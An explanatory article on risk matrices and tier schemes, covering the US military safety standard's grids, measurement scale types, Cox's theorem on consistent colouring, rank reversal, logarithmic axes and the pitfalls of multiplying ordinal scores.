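# Risk matrices and tiered risk levels: what they can and cannot say when hazards are compared or added up

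## Risk matrices, ordinal scales and tiers: the background

A risk matrix is a table for rating hazards. Its rows show how likely a harmful event is, its columns show how bad it would be, and each cell holds a rating such as Low, Medium or High, usually colour-coded. Safety engineers use these tables for weapons, offshore platforms, cars and ordinary workplaces. A tier scheme is simpler because it has a single ordered list of levels, and people assign a risk, a laboratory or a piece of technology to one of them. Matrices and tiers both rank things without measuring them, and most arguments about them are over which uses of a ranking are valid.

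### One matrix, two hazards

This matrix comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment that most engineers know by its number, MIL-STD-882E. (The original has one more row, Eliminated, for hazards that a redesign has removed.)

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
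| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose an armoured vehicle has two faults. A hydraulic hose tends to burst and scald whoever is working on it, badly enough that they miss a few days of work. Fuel can also pool near the hot exhaust, where a fire could kill the crew.

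The engineer rates the hose first. Under the standard's definitions, an injury that causes at least one lost working day is Marginal, and an event that "will occur several times in the life of an item" is Probable. The cell for Marginal and Probable is labelled Serious. The fire could kill someone, so its severity is Catastrophic, and its likelihood is "unlikely, but possible", which is Remote. The cell for Catastrophic and Remote is also labelled Serious.

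The matrix combines two judgements about each hazard into one risk level, and here both hazards get the same level. The level affects who must approve the risk. Someone with the proper authority must accept each risk before the vehicle exposes anybody to it, and for High and Serious risks the representative of the future users must also formally agree.

The engineer needed no accident statistics for any of this. The Department prefers numbers where good ones exist, and it uses Improbable for probabilities below roughly one in a million. It considers reliance on the verbal descriptions "necessary and appropriate" when there is no frequency data.

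### The vocabulary

A hazard is a source of possible harm. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), an earlier edition of the same standard, counts fuel in the wrong place as a hazard, but not fuel itself. Likelihood is how probable or frequent the harmful event is, expressed in words, bands or numbers. Severity is how much harm follows if the event occurs; other documents call this "impact" or "consequence".

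Severity is hard to rate when one hazard can have many outcomes. A fire may do no harm or kill several people, and *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page for its project teams, notes that it can be hard to choose which combination of likelihood and consequence to enter. The 1977 US text uses the worst potential consequence. The likelihood should then be that of the worst outcome, but a careless analyst may enter the likelihood of any fire instead.

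When likelihood and severity are both real quantities, their product is the expected loss:

expected loss = likelihood × severity

A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $10,000. Expected loss is the usual measure for judging a matrix, but not the only possible one, since a person may reasonably dread one disaster more than many small losses with the same total. The 2012 standard defines risk more loosely, as "a combination" of severity and probability. It does not specify how to combine them, and labels such as "Remote" and "Catastrophic" cannot be multiplied.

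Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882* uses "initial risk" for the first assessment, which then serves as a fixed baseline, and "target risk" for the level that the programme manager plans to reach. The 1993 edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, defines "residual risk" more narrowly, as the risk from significant hazards for which controls are unknown, unplanned or incomplete.

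### Four kinds of scale

The standard vocabulary for ratings comes from psychology. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. To resolve this, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that measurement in the broadest sense is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale can be identified by how far its numbers could be changed without making it unfit for its purpose.

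| Scale | Everyday example | What it settles | Harmless changes to the numbers | Suitable average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different | Any swap of labels | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Which is more | Anything that keeps the order | Median |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | How far apart | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Mean |
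| Ratio | Length, weight, a count of eggs | How many times as much | Multiply by a positive constant | Mean |

Each scale also allows everything that the scales above it allow. Celsius is an interval scale, so it supports comparisons of differences but not ratios. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the same steps are also equal in Fahrenheit. The number 20 is twice 10, but the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, so the ratio depends on the system used.

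An ordinal scale gives the order of its categories but not the distances between them, so a comparison of mean ratings can depend on which numbers are used as labels. Suppose two factories each have three accidents, which inspectors rate from 1 (mild) to 4 (worst). The first factory's ratings are 1, 1 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2 and 3. The second looks worse because its mean is about 2.33, compared with 2 for the first. If the worst category is numbered 10 instead of 4, the accidents and the order of the categories stay the same, but the first factory's mean rises to 4 and it now looks worse. The medians are 1 and 2 under either numbering.

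Stevens wrote that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means on ordinal data, but he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He held that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps between categories are unequal. Some statisticians reject the whole typology as a guide to method. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users never dealt with the classical criticisms and ignored decades of progress in data analysis. That dispute is mainly about how far the scale type should determine which statistics are used, and it does not remove the problem in the factory example.

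Money, deaths and probabilities are ratio quantities, but a severity category is not, although it may be based on them. In the 2012 standard, a loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million is Critical, and a loss of $10 million or more is Catastrophic. A reader who knows these limits knows slightly more than the order of the categories. However, a Critical loss and a Catastrophic one may differ by a single dollar or by a factor of a thousand. The categories also cover injuries and environmental damage, which have no dollar limits.

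### Where the matrix came from

*Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, by McAllister and Turner, traces the risk matrix through the editions of the standard. A 1966 military specification for aircraft, space and electronics had neither levels nor a matrix. The first MIL-STD-882, in July 1969, had only hazard levels. The 1977 revision added probability levels, and matrices first appeared in 1984, in an appendix to 882B. Arithmetic on the categories is older than the matrix, since the 1977 text suggests, as an example, that analysts assign numbers to the severity and probability categories and rank hazards by some mathematical combination of them.

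Later editions attached probabilities to the words. In 882C, Frequent meant more than one in ten, and the lower limits of Probable, Occasional and Remote were one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in a million. Remote therefore spans a factor of a thousand, while Probable and Occasional each span a factor of ten. McAllister and Turner explain that there were too few levels to go down one power of ten at a time, and that "one in a million" came from munitions work, where so low a probability seemed out of reach. They describe the numbers as "Done by committee (like a camel)". They also note that 882C did not specify whether the figures applied to one vehicle or the whole fleet. In 2000, 882D applied them to the individual item.

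The words on the axes changed little over the years, but the ratings in the cells did change. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reprints an example matrix from 882C with three ratings instead of four. On that matrix the scalding hose is Medium and the fuel fire is High, while in the 2012 edition they have the same rating.

The standard is still in force. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is a light revision of the 2012 text. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one of its test organisations, states that "High" in the military matrix is equivalent to "High" in the organisation's own grid.

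Risk matrices also spread well beyond weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence collects examples from an international standard on risk assessment techniques (IEC 31010), the offshore oil and gas industry and the International Maritime Organization, alongside an older British defence standard with classes from A to D. The examples differ in the number of ratings and in which way the axes run; three to eight bands per axis is typical. *Risk Assessment Matrices* (Childs, 2022) describes matrices as widely used in the process industries, and *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* (Jensen and Hansen, 2020) treats them as the usual format in occupational health and safety.

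### Why organisations like it

Risk matrices are appealing largely because they can be used with almost no data. Early in the design of a new system, when changes are cheapest, it is usually impossible to quantify the probability of an accident, as the Department of Defense conceded in 1977 and again in 1993. A few people who know similar equipment can still fill in a matrix in an afternoon.

A risk matrix is easy to show to others. The UK Ministry of Defence values it because non-specialists can understand it and because it filters out minor risks so that senior managers see the main ones. It can also show injuries, pollution and financial loss on one page, if they can be expressed in common units. Even Krisper, who wants to abolish risk matrices, credits them with simplicity, traffic-light colours and a long record of use, and he observes that people use them when data are scarce.

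### Tiers

A risk matrix combines two ratings into one, but a tier scheme doesn't have to combine ratings. Its levels can describe how large a risk is, how capable a system is, or how much protection the rules require. The labels look alike in all three cases, so a reader has to check what "Level 3" refers to.

The four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes are a clear example of levels that prescribe protection. At level 1, with organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, staff can work on an open bench and wash their hands afterwards. Level 2 adds restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for procedures that create droplets or splashes. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious disease through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires controlled airflow into the laboratory. At level 4, researchers handling Ebola wear air-supplied suits or use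 sealed cabinets.

A biosafety level specifies the precautions a laboratory must take. It does not measure the danger, and level 4 is not twice level 2 in any sense. It also does not give the residual risk, since a well-run level 4 laboratory may be safer for the neighbours than a careless one at level 2. Biologists classify the organisms themselves separately, into risk groups, and the same organism may call for different biosafety levels depending on what the researchers intend to do with it.

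Some schemes use a matrix to assign a tier. In the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers rate a dangerous situation for severity, exposure and controllability, and the three ratings together give a letter from A to D. According to Krisper, the letter then determines how demanding the development work has to be. AI developers have adopted tiers in their own safety frameworks, with levels for what a model can do and for the safeguards around it.

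### Four jobs for a rating

People ask at least four different things of these ratings, and a scheme may be good at one of them and useless at another.

The most modest use is sorting hazards for attention. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix as a "coarse sift" early in a project, before detailed analysis. The sort is valid if the top group contains, with few exceptions, the hazards that most deserve a closer look. Ties and swaps between hazards near the cutoff do no harm, but placing a potentially disastrous hazard in the bottom group does.

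To be valid for comparing two hazards, ratings also have to meet two conditions: the hazard with the higher rating must have the higher expected loss, and hazards with equal ratings must be close enough to treat alike. If one hazard is both more likely and more severe, its position on the two axes is enough to rank it higher. But the hose is more likely and the fire is more severe, so the order of the categories on each axis cannot determine which should rank higher. Whoever filled in the cells decided that in advance, for every pair with the same trade-off. Such pairs are central to the best-known critique of matrices, by the risk analyst Tony Cox. The Ministry points out that two systems may also differ in how many people they expose and how often they run, so using the same matrix for both does not by itself make their ratings comparable.

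A director with forty hazards on a list will want to know the organisation's total exposure. A total is valid if it rises and falls with the sum of the expected losses, which requires amounts in a common unit, on a ratio scale. It should also stay the same when somebody lists the same hazards differently. The Ministry warns of "accident splitting", where an analyst enters one safety issue as two or more separate accidents, each of which then appears to carry a lower risk.

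The last use of a rating is to track change, usually to find out whether a safeguard worked. According to Jensen (2024), in *Seven Attributes of Risk Assessment Matrixes*, the purposes of a matrix include measuring risk before and after a safety activity and deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable. A rating is valid for this use if it changes when the risk changes by an amount that matters, and stays the same when only the assessor or the wording has changed. The Department of Defense guards against one kind of false change with a rule that no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard to Eliminated. When the number is a level of protection, a higher number can mean lower risk. For example, moving an experiment from a level 2 laboratory to a level 3 one raises the number and should lower the risk.

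## What a coloured grid can rank correctly

The scalding hose and the fuel fire got the same rating because the people who designed the military grid had decided in advance how to trade likelihood against severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Tony Cox (2008) worked out mathematically how well any such trade-off can match the underlying expected losses. Organisations were already using matrices for terrorism, highway construction and climate risk, but he found little rigorous research on whether the matrices improved decisions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, explains the argument step by step.

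### Why grids and equal-risk lines never fit

Likelihood and severity can be plotted on scales from 0 to 1, with severity increasing to the right and likelihood increasing upwards. The military grid has severity running the other way. An equal-risk line joins all the pairs with the same expected loss. For an expected loss of 0.2, the line passes through severity 0.2 with likelihood 1, severity 0.4 with likelihood 0.5, and severity 1 with likelihood 0.2. The line is a hyperbola that falls all the way from left to right.

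The borders between cells are vertical or horizontal, so they cannot follow a line of equal risk. Each cell holds hazards with different expected losses, and an equal-risk line may pass through cells of different colours. No grid with more than one colour can give every pair of equal risks the same rating.

Cox therefore proposed three weaker conditions, which mostly concern the top rating (red) and the bottom rating (green) and place few limits on the ratings in between.

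Weak consistency requires every hazard in a red cell to have a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green cell. A grid that doesn't meet this requirement can't reliably separate the worst risks from the mildest.

Betweenness requires that any straight line from a green cell to a red one pass through a cell of another colour if both likelihood and severity increase along it. Otherwise, tiny increases in the two estimates could move a hazard from the lowest rating to the highest.

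Consistent colouring requires equal risks to get equal colours as far as a grid allows. A cell is red if it contains risks at least as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. A cell is green if it contains risks at least as low as those in other green cells and none as high as those in any red cell. A cell may have a middle colour only if it lies between a red and a green cell, or if it contains some risks higher than those in a red cell and others lower than those in a green one.

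### The two lemmas

Cox's first lemma is that under weak consistency a red cell can never share an edge with a green cell.

Suppose a red cell lies directly to the right of a green one, and their shared edge is at severity 0.5 and runs from, say, likelihood 0.5 to 1. A green hazard just left of the edge, near its top, might have severity 0.49 and likelihood 0.95, for an expected loss of 0.47. A red hazard just right of the edge, near its bottom, might have severity 0.51 and likelihood 0.55, for an expected loss of 0.28. The green hazard has the larger expected loss, which violates weak consistency.

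The same result holds for other numbers, because the equal-risk line through the middle of the shared edge slopes downwards. Part of the green cell therefore always lies above the line, and part of the red cell always lies below it. If the red cell sits on top of the green one instead, the same argument works with likelihood and severity swapped.

The second lemma is that no red cell can appear in the bottom row or the left column if the bottom-left cell is green. A hazard in that corner with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.1, for example, has an expected loss of 0.01. Every cell in the bottom row includes likelihoods down to zero, so each contains hazards with an expected loss below 0.01, however severe they are. The same is true of the left column, where severities go down to zero. If any of these cells were red, it would contain some risks smaller than the hazard in the green corner.

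A grid therefore needs at least three colours, because if it had only red and green, a red cell would share an edge with a green cell somewhere.

### The theorem and the one colouring it leaves

By Cox's theorem, if a grid meets all three conditions, every cell in the left column and the bottom row is green, and no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom is red.

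Once the outer cells are known to be green, no cell in the second row or column can be red, because it would share an edge with a green one. The outer cells themselves cannot be red, by the second lemma. They all contain the same very small risks as the green corner, which under consistent colouring is a reason to make them green, and betweenness rules out a middle colour for any that remain. Eight to Late gives only a plausibility argument for the outer cells being green and refers readers to Cox for the full proof.

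The theorem allows only one colouring of a 3×3 grid with three colours. The five cells in the left column and bottom row are green. Of the other four, only the top-right cell is outside the second row and column, so it must be the red one. The two cells that share an edge with it cannot be green. The centre cell cannot be green either, because a rising line could then pass directly from green to red through the corner where the centre and top-right cells meet, so all three must be yellow.

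| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

In a 4×4 grid with equal bands, every hazard in the four cells beyond the second row and column has an expected loss of at least 0.25, and every hazard in the green border has an expected loss of at most 0.25. Consistent colouring therefore makes all four cells red.

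| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In both tables the colour depends only on the lower of the hazard's likelihood and severity bands. A hazard in the lowest likelihood band is green even if its severity is the worst possible. On a 3×3 grid with equal bands, that includes a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the scale.

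This is a strange requirement for a safety tool, and the colouring still allows misrankings. The 30% chance of the worst outcome is green with an expected loss of 0.30, while a hazard with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.35 is yellow with an expected loss of only about 0.12. The conditions ensure that red and green hazards are ranked correctly against each other, but a comparison that involves yellow can still be wrong.

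Few organisations colour their grids this way. The oil-industry magazine JPT reported that most of the papers examined for one of its articles contained illogically coloured grids, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. The military grids also fail, though the 2012 grid fails less than the one in 882C. On the example grid from 882C, a hazard that moves up one step on each axis, from Improbable and Critical to Remote and Catastrophic, jumps from Low to High without passing through Medium, which breaks betweenness. On the 2012 grid, the same move goes from Medium to Serious.

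Both grids still have ratings above Low in the Improbable row, where the theorem requires the lowest rating throughout. The 2012 grid rates a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10 million as Medium, although the expected loss is one cent. It rates a one-in-two-hundred chance of losing $1,000, with an expected loss of $5, as Low. These expected losses are trivial, and the designers may well have wanted to draw attention to every catastrophe, partly because an estimate of one in a billion deserves little trust. But readers need to know that the grid then no longer ranks hazards by expected loss.

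### How much the ratings leave undecided

Range compression, the less dramatic of the two faults Cox describes, gives the same rating to hazards with very different risks. If Remote keeps its limits from 882C, it covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand, and a Critical loss runs from $1 million to $10 million. Hazards that are both Remote and Critical therefore have expected losses from $1 to $10,000, but all of them are rated Medium.

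Cox writes that a typical matrix can "correctly and unambiguously" compare very few randomly drawn pairs of hazards, and he gives "less than 10%" as an example. A comparison is unambiguous only if the two ratings guarantee the order of the hazards wherever they sit inside their cells. A random draw requires an assumption about how hazards are distributed, and Eight to Late uses the simplest one, that likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

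In a 2×2 grid with both cuts at 0.5, a hazard is high if both attributes are above the cut, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. Only a comparison of a high hazard with a low one is certain to be right. A quarter of hazards are high and a quarter are low, so such pairs make up 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight, of all pairs. On the theorem's own grids with equal bands, the share of red-green pairs is 12% for 3×3 and 22% for 4×4. These shares are all above 10%, so Cox's figure is best taken as he offered it, as an example, because the share changes with the grid and the hazards.

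A grid may still rank two hazards correctly when their ratings don't guarantee the order. On the 2×2 grid, under the same even spread, three in eight pairs of hazards are ties. When a low hazard is compared with a medium one, the low one has the higher expected loss about 17% of the time. The order is wrong about 2% of the time when a medium hazard is compared with a high one. Among all pairs with different ratings, the grid orders roughly 92% correctly, so the low figure for unambiguous comparisons is not an error rate. These results depend heavily on the even spread, and real hazards often aren't distributed that way.

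### A fuel leak that outranks a bigger one

Rank reversal can occur with realistic numbers. Krisper retells a case from Cox's paper that uses the 882C grid. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to more than 50 pounds a week. Another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in Frequent, the highest frequency category. The first leak is rated Medium because the severity of spilling an ounce is Negligible. The second is rated High, whether the severity of spilling ten pounds is Marginal or perhaps Critical.

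A leak of five ounces an hour loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. The leak with the lower rating therefore loses more than five times as much fuel as the one with the higher rating.

The reversal happens because Frequent has no upper limit. The frequency scale barely distinguishes a spill that happens once a week from one that happens 840 times a week, since the analyst has no higher category to choose, while the severity scale still separates an ounce from ten pounds. The 2012 grid has the same gap, and rates the small leak Medium and the weekly spill Serious or High. An analyst could avoid the reversal by treating the small leak as one continuous hazard and rating a week's total, but the rating would then depend on how someone chose to describe the leak.

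The example also assumes that each pound of spilt fuel does the same harm, whether it comes from one large spill or many small ones. If a ten-pound spill could start a fire and a one-ounce spill could not, the High rating might be sensible.

### When severe hazards are rare

Cox's most quoted warning is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be the less likely ones. His example uses the 2×2 grid with cuts at 0.5. Suppose that for every hazard

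likelihood + severity = 0.75

| Severity | Likelihood | Expected loss | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the balanced hazards in the middle of the table are the biggest risks. These are the hazards with both attributes under 0.5, which the grid rates low. The rating changes from low to medium where one attribute is 0.5 and the other is 0.25, which gives an expected loss of 0.125. Every low hazard has an expected loss above that figure, while every medium hazard is below it. No hazard is rated high, because its attributes would have to sum to at least 1.

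Whenever two of these hazards have different ratings, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. If the hazards are spread evenly along the line and a manager breaks ties by tossing a coin, she ranks 28% of pairs correctly. If she ignored the matrix and tossed a coin for every pair, she would rank 50% correctly.

This result depends on the sum of the two attributes and the grid's colouring, as well as on the negative correlation. If the sum is 1.25 instead of 0.75, the correlation is just as negative, but the balanced hazards now have both attributes above 0.5. They get the high rating, and every comparison between different ratings is right. A 2×2 grid also cannot satisfy betweenness, and this one has medium cells in its bottom row and left column, where the theorem requires green. The theorem's 3×3 grid puts the hazards with a sum of 0.75 in the right order, with the balanced ones yellow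 and the rest green, but about 80% of pairs are ties. A steeper relationship between the attributes would still make the 3×3 grid misrank hazards, because in the earlier example of a green hazard at 0.30 and a yellow one at 0.12, the more severe hazard is the less likely.

Negative correlation between frequency and severity is probably common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk managers have spent years making the worst events rarer, which pushes hazards into this pattern. They also looked for the fault in real data on twelve infections that a Canadian patient could catch from a blood transfusion. The frequencies came mostly from blood donors between 1987 and 1996. They gave each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000 by judgement, and built a matrix on criteria from the UK's National Health Service,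 with bands that grow tenfold at each step. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81.

The twelve infections showed range compression, with expected losses in the low category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. They showed no rank reversal. Epstein-Barr virus, a medium risk, scored 90, while the largest low risk, a minor infection called TT virus, scored 3. The researchers produced a reversal only by fitting a curve to the twelve infections and generating four artificial ones from it. Two of the four fell in the medium category with scores of 0.21 and 0.5, below TT virus.

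Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that Cox's theoretical concern was valid but had limited practical scope in these data. That seems fair, but the data covered only twelve infections, none rated above medium, so the grid had few chances to rank them wrongly. The test was also easier than Cox's because it used tenfold bands instead of equal steps.

### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Multiplication becomes addition:

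log(expected loss) = log(likelihood) + log(severity)

When both axes are logarithmic, lines of equal risk are straight diagonals. If each band covers a factor of ten, the cells along a diagonal all contain the same range of expected losses, so a designer can give them one colour. This is an improvement over equal steps, where the cells in the bottom row contain risks down to zero.

When each likelihood and severity band spans a factor of ten, expected losses within one cell can differ by a factor of 100, because a hazard at the top of both bands is ten times as likely and ten times as severe as one at the bottom of both. The UK Ministry of Defence warns its project teams about this spread and concludes that a matrix can show large differences in risk but should not be used to check compliance with a numerical target.

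Expected losses on neighbouring diagonals also overlap. A cell covering likelihoods from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and losses from $1 million to $10 million, has expected losses from $1,000 to $100,000. One likelihood band higher, they run from $10,000 to $1 million, so a hazard with an expected loss of $90,000 in the lower cell can rank below one with an expected loss of $20,000 in the upper cell. Two bands higher, the range starts at $100,000, so the grid always ranks hazards two or more diagonals apart correctly. If hazards are spread evenly within their cells on a logarithmic scale, the grid misranks one in 24 pairs from neighbouring diagonals.

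Only one of Cox's two lemmas always holds on these axes. Equal-risk lines still slope downwards, so red and green still cannot share an edge. But the proof that the bottom row cannot be red relied on likelihoods reaching zero, and a logarithmic axis has no zero. If the lowest band has a floor, say one in a million, a sufficiently severe hazard in that row can have a large expected loss and warrant a high rating. Many real grids have no such floor. The "Improbable" band on the 2012 military grid covers everything below about one in a million, so the objection to a red bottom row still applies to that grid.

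Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) presents a matrix with logarithmic axes and a new scheme for assigning categories. In his hypothetical example, it separated hazards better when their risks covered a wide range. He also compared the design with rules that others had proposed for matrices, but did not claim to have removed the problem of negative correlation. Vatanpour and colleagues quote him as finding ordinary matrices "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" for such hazards. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, also considers linear axes a flaw and logarithmic axes the remedy.

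In 2015 Duijm went further, recommending logarithmic scales and a colouring in which the rating never falls as likelihood or severity rises. He also proposed replacing the cells with a continuous diagram, on which the analyst plots each hazard as a point. This removes range compression, because two hazards that differ by a factor of 50 appear at visibly different places. However, the analyst must supply a number for each axis, and that number may be a guess. Duijm recognised this uncertainty as a difficulty for his diagram. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars, which at least show how uncertain the estimate is.

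Cox also suggested using data on past hazards to improve a grid. With enough data, analysts could estimate how likelihood and severity vary together and use statistical methods to place the bands where they best separate the hazards.

### Caution, or abolition?

The last line of Cox's abstract advises that risk matrices "should be used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded ...". Critics often cite Cox as if he had told everyone to stop using them. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who also promotes software for building matrices, has rightly objected to this for years. *Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023) cites that last line, and *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) quotes Cox's view that giving up matrices is unattractive because they are "too widespread (and convenient)". Krisper's call to abolish matrices goes beyond Cox's advice.

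Talbot complains that critics test badly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses a 2×2 grid. This has some force against the negative-correlation example, which does not work against a well-coloured 3×3 grid. But it does not answer the theorem, which covers grids of any size, or the reversals that remain on a correctly coloured grid.

Talbot responds to the criticism that risk matrices have poor resolution by saying that a list of several hundred risks can usually be reduced to 30 to 50, and that plotting 20 on a 5×5 grid is feasible. A shorter list is easier to read, but the share of pairs that the ratings can separate depends on the grid and on where the hazards fall in it, not on how many there are. He also claims that no tool can unambiguously compare more than a small fraction of random pairs, but any method that produces accurate expected losses can compare all of them. His claim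 is reasonable only if the estimates are so uncertain that their ranges overlap, and that uncertainty would limit the matrix as well.

Talbot's best argument is that any risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Weak consistency is close to what a ranking needs for this first sift. The important exception is a rare catastrophe that the grid has coloured green, which a manager who looks only at the red and yellow cells will never see. On equal-step axes, the theorem requires that catastrophe to be green.

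Talbot accepts the arithmetic. In another article, he plots five hypothetical risks, including a 50% chance of losing $1 million, and all five come out as medium. He calls this "an unpleasant truth" about matrices.

### How much depends on expected loss

Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) notes that the theorem rests on tacit assumptions as well as the three conditions, the most obvious being that risk is measured as likelihood times severity. A reader who rejects this measure, expected loss, may feel entitled to ignore all of this.

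Glen Alleman, who worked on crewed spaceflight, raised a version of the objection in the comments on the earlier post. He argued that probability and impact each have a spread of possible values, so nobody can just multiply two single numbers. The blog's author agreed that this was strictly true, but replied that Cox's results apply to people who define risk by a formula, as many project managers do because they have no way to find out how the two quantities vary together.

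The lemmas rest on weaker assumptions than the objection implies. The proof that red and green cells cannot share an edge works for any smooth measure of risk that rises with likelihood and severity. Near a shared edge, a green hazard and a red one can have almost the same severity, so if the green hazard is much more likely, it is the greater risk on any such measure. The proof for the bottom row also assumes that the risk from a harmful event approaches zero as its likelihood does. Someone who counts 1,000 deaths in one event as far worse than 1,000 separate deaths can accept this assumption, and would have to reject it only if they regarded some outcomes as infinitely bad.

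The worked numbers depend more on how severity is counted. Suppose that severity counts as its square, so that a disaster twice as severe is four times as bad. In the example where likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, a medium hazard with severity 0.6 and likelihood 0.15 now scores 0.054, and a low hazard with severity 0.3 and likelihood 0.45 scores 0.041. The matrix ranks this pair correctly, so it is no longer wrong every time.

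The transfusion study shows how much a risk ranking can depend on the severity scores. TT virus, with a severity of 10 and a frequency of 0.3, has an expected loss of 3. HIV, with a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, has an expected loss of 0.1. By this calculation, the minor infection is 30 times as great a risk as HIV. If that seems absurd, the fault may lie in the severity scores or in expected loss itself, and a matrix that ranked HIV higher would be wrong only under the researchers' assumptions. *Some limitations of frequency as a component of risk*, a note from Cox's own consultancy, questions the formula's treatment of frequency. It argues that the less frequent of two equally severe risks is not necessarily the better one to have.

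*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) sets weather warning levels without multiplying likelihood by severity. It requires that the warning level never falls as a hazard becomes more certain or more severe, and that every cell in the left column and the bottom row has the lowest level. The second rule prevents constant warnings. The UK Met Office's matrix has some yellow cells in the bottom row, and since severe weather is always at least "unlikely", a forecaster who took the grid literally would have a warning out every day. In practice the Met Office waits for some small positive likelihood. Taggart and Wilke never compute an expected loss, but they assign the outer cells the same level as Cox does.

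Taggart and Wilke also describe a case where the warnings rank two forecasts in the wrong order, whatever measure of risk is used. Suppose a service has separate categories for moderate, severe and extreme weather, and issues a yellow warning when the chance of moderate weather reaches 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance of each category. All three fall short of 10%, so there is no warning. Another forecast gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse, so there is a yellow warning. But the first forecast has a 27% chance of moderate weather or worse, against 11% for the second, and only the first has any chance of severe or extreme weather. Taggart and Wilke fix this by redefining the columns as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster selects a likelihood for each column, and the service issues the highest warning level among the selected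 cells.

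## Adding and multiplying ordinal scores

The military grid needs no arithmetic, because its designers wrote a rating into every cell. Many organisations use a formula instead. They number the categories on each axis, multiply or add each hazard's numbers, and sort the hazards by the result. A formula gives a finer ranking than three or four colours, and it can handle more than two axes, which would be awkward to draw. But the ranking depends on the numbers somebody chose for the categories.

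### Rankings that change with the labels

Suppose likelihood and severity each have five categories, numbered 1 to 5. A hazard with the lowest likelihood and the highest severity scores 1 × 5 = 5. Another with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6 and ranks higher. If the designers had numbered the same categories 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the scores would be 16 and 8, and the first hazard would rank higher.

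| Numbers for the five categories | Operation | Hazard in categories 1 and 5 | Hazard in categories 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Multiply | 5 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Multiply | 16 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Add | 6 | 5 |

The hazards and the order of the categories are the same in every row. The ranking of the hazards also flips if the analyst keeps the numbers 1 to 5 and adds them, as the last row shows.

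In measurement theory, a statement about ratings is meaningful only if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. On an ordinal scale, as Stevens defined it, any numbers that keep the categories in order are equally valid, so the statement's truth must be the same for all of them. "The second hazard has the higher score" is true with one set of numbers and false with another, so it is not meaningful.

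The same thing happens with any pair of hazards where one is more likely and the other more severe. The designers can give either hazard the higher score by sufficiently widening the gap between the two labels on the axis where it ranks higher. This works for sums, and for products of positive labels. When one hazard ranks at least as high on both axes, it scores at least as high under any labels, but the categories already show that order. The arithmetic therefore adds only the effect of the labels to the order of the categories.

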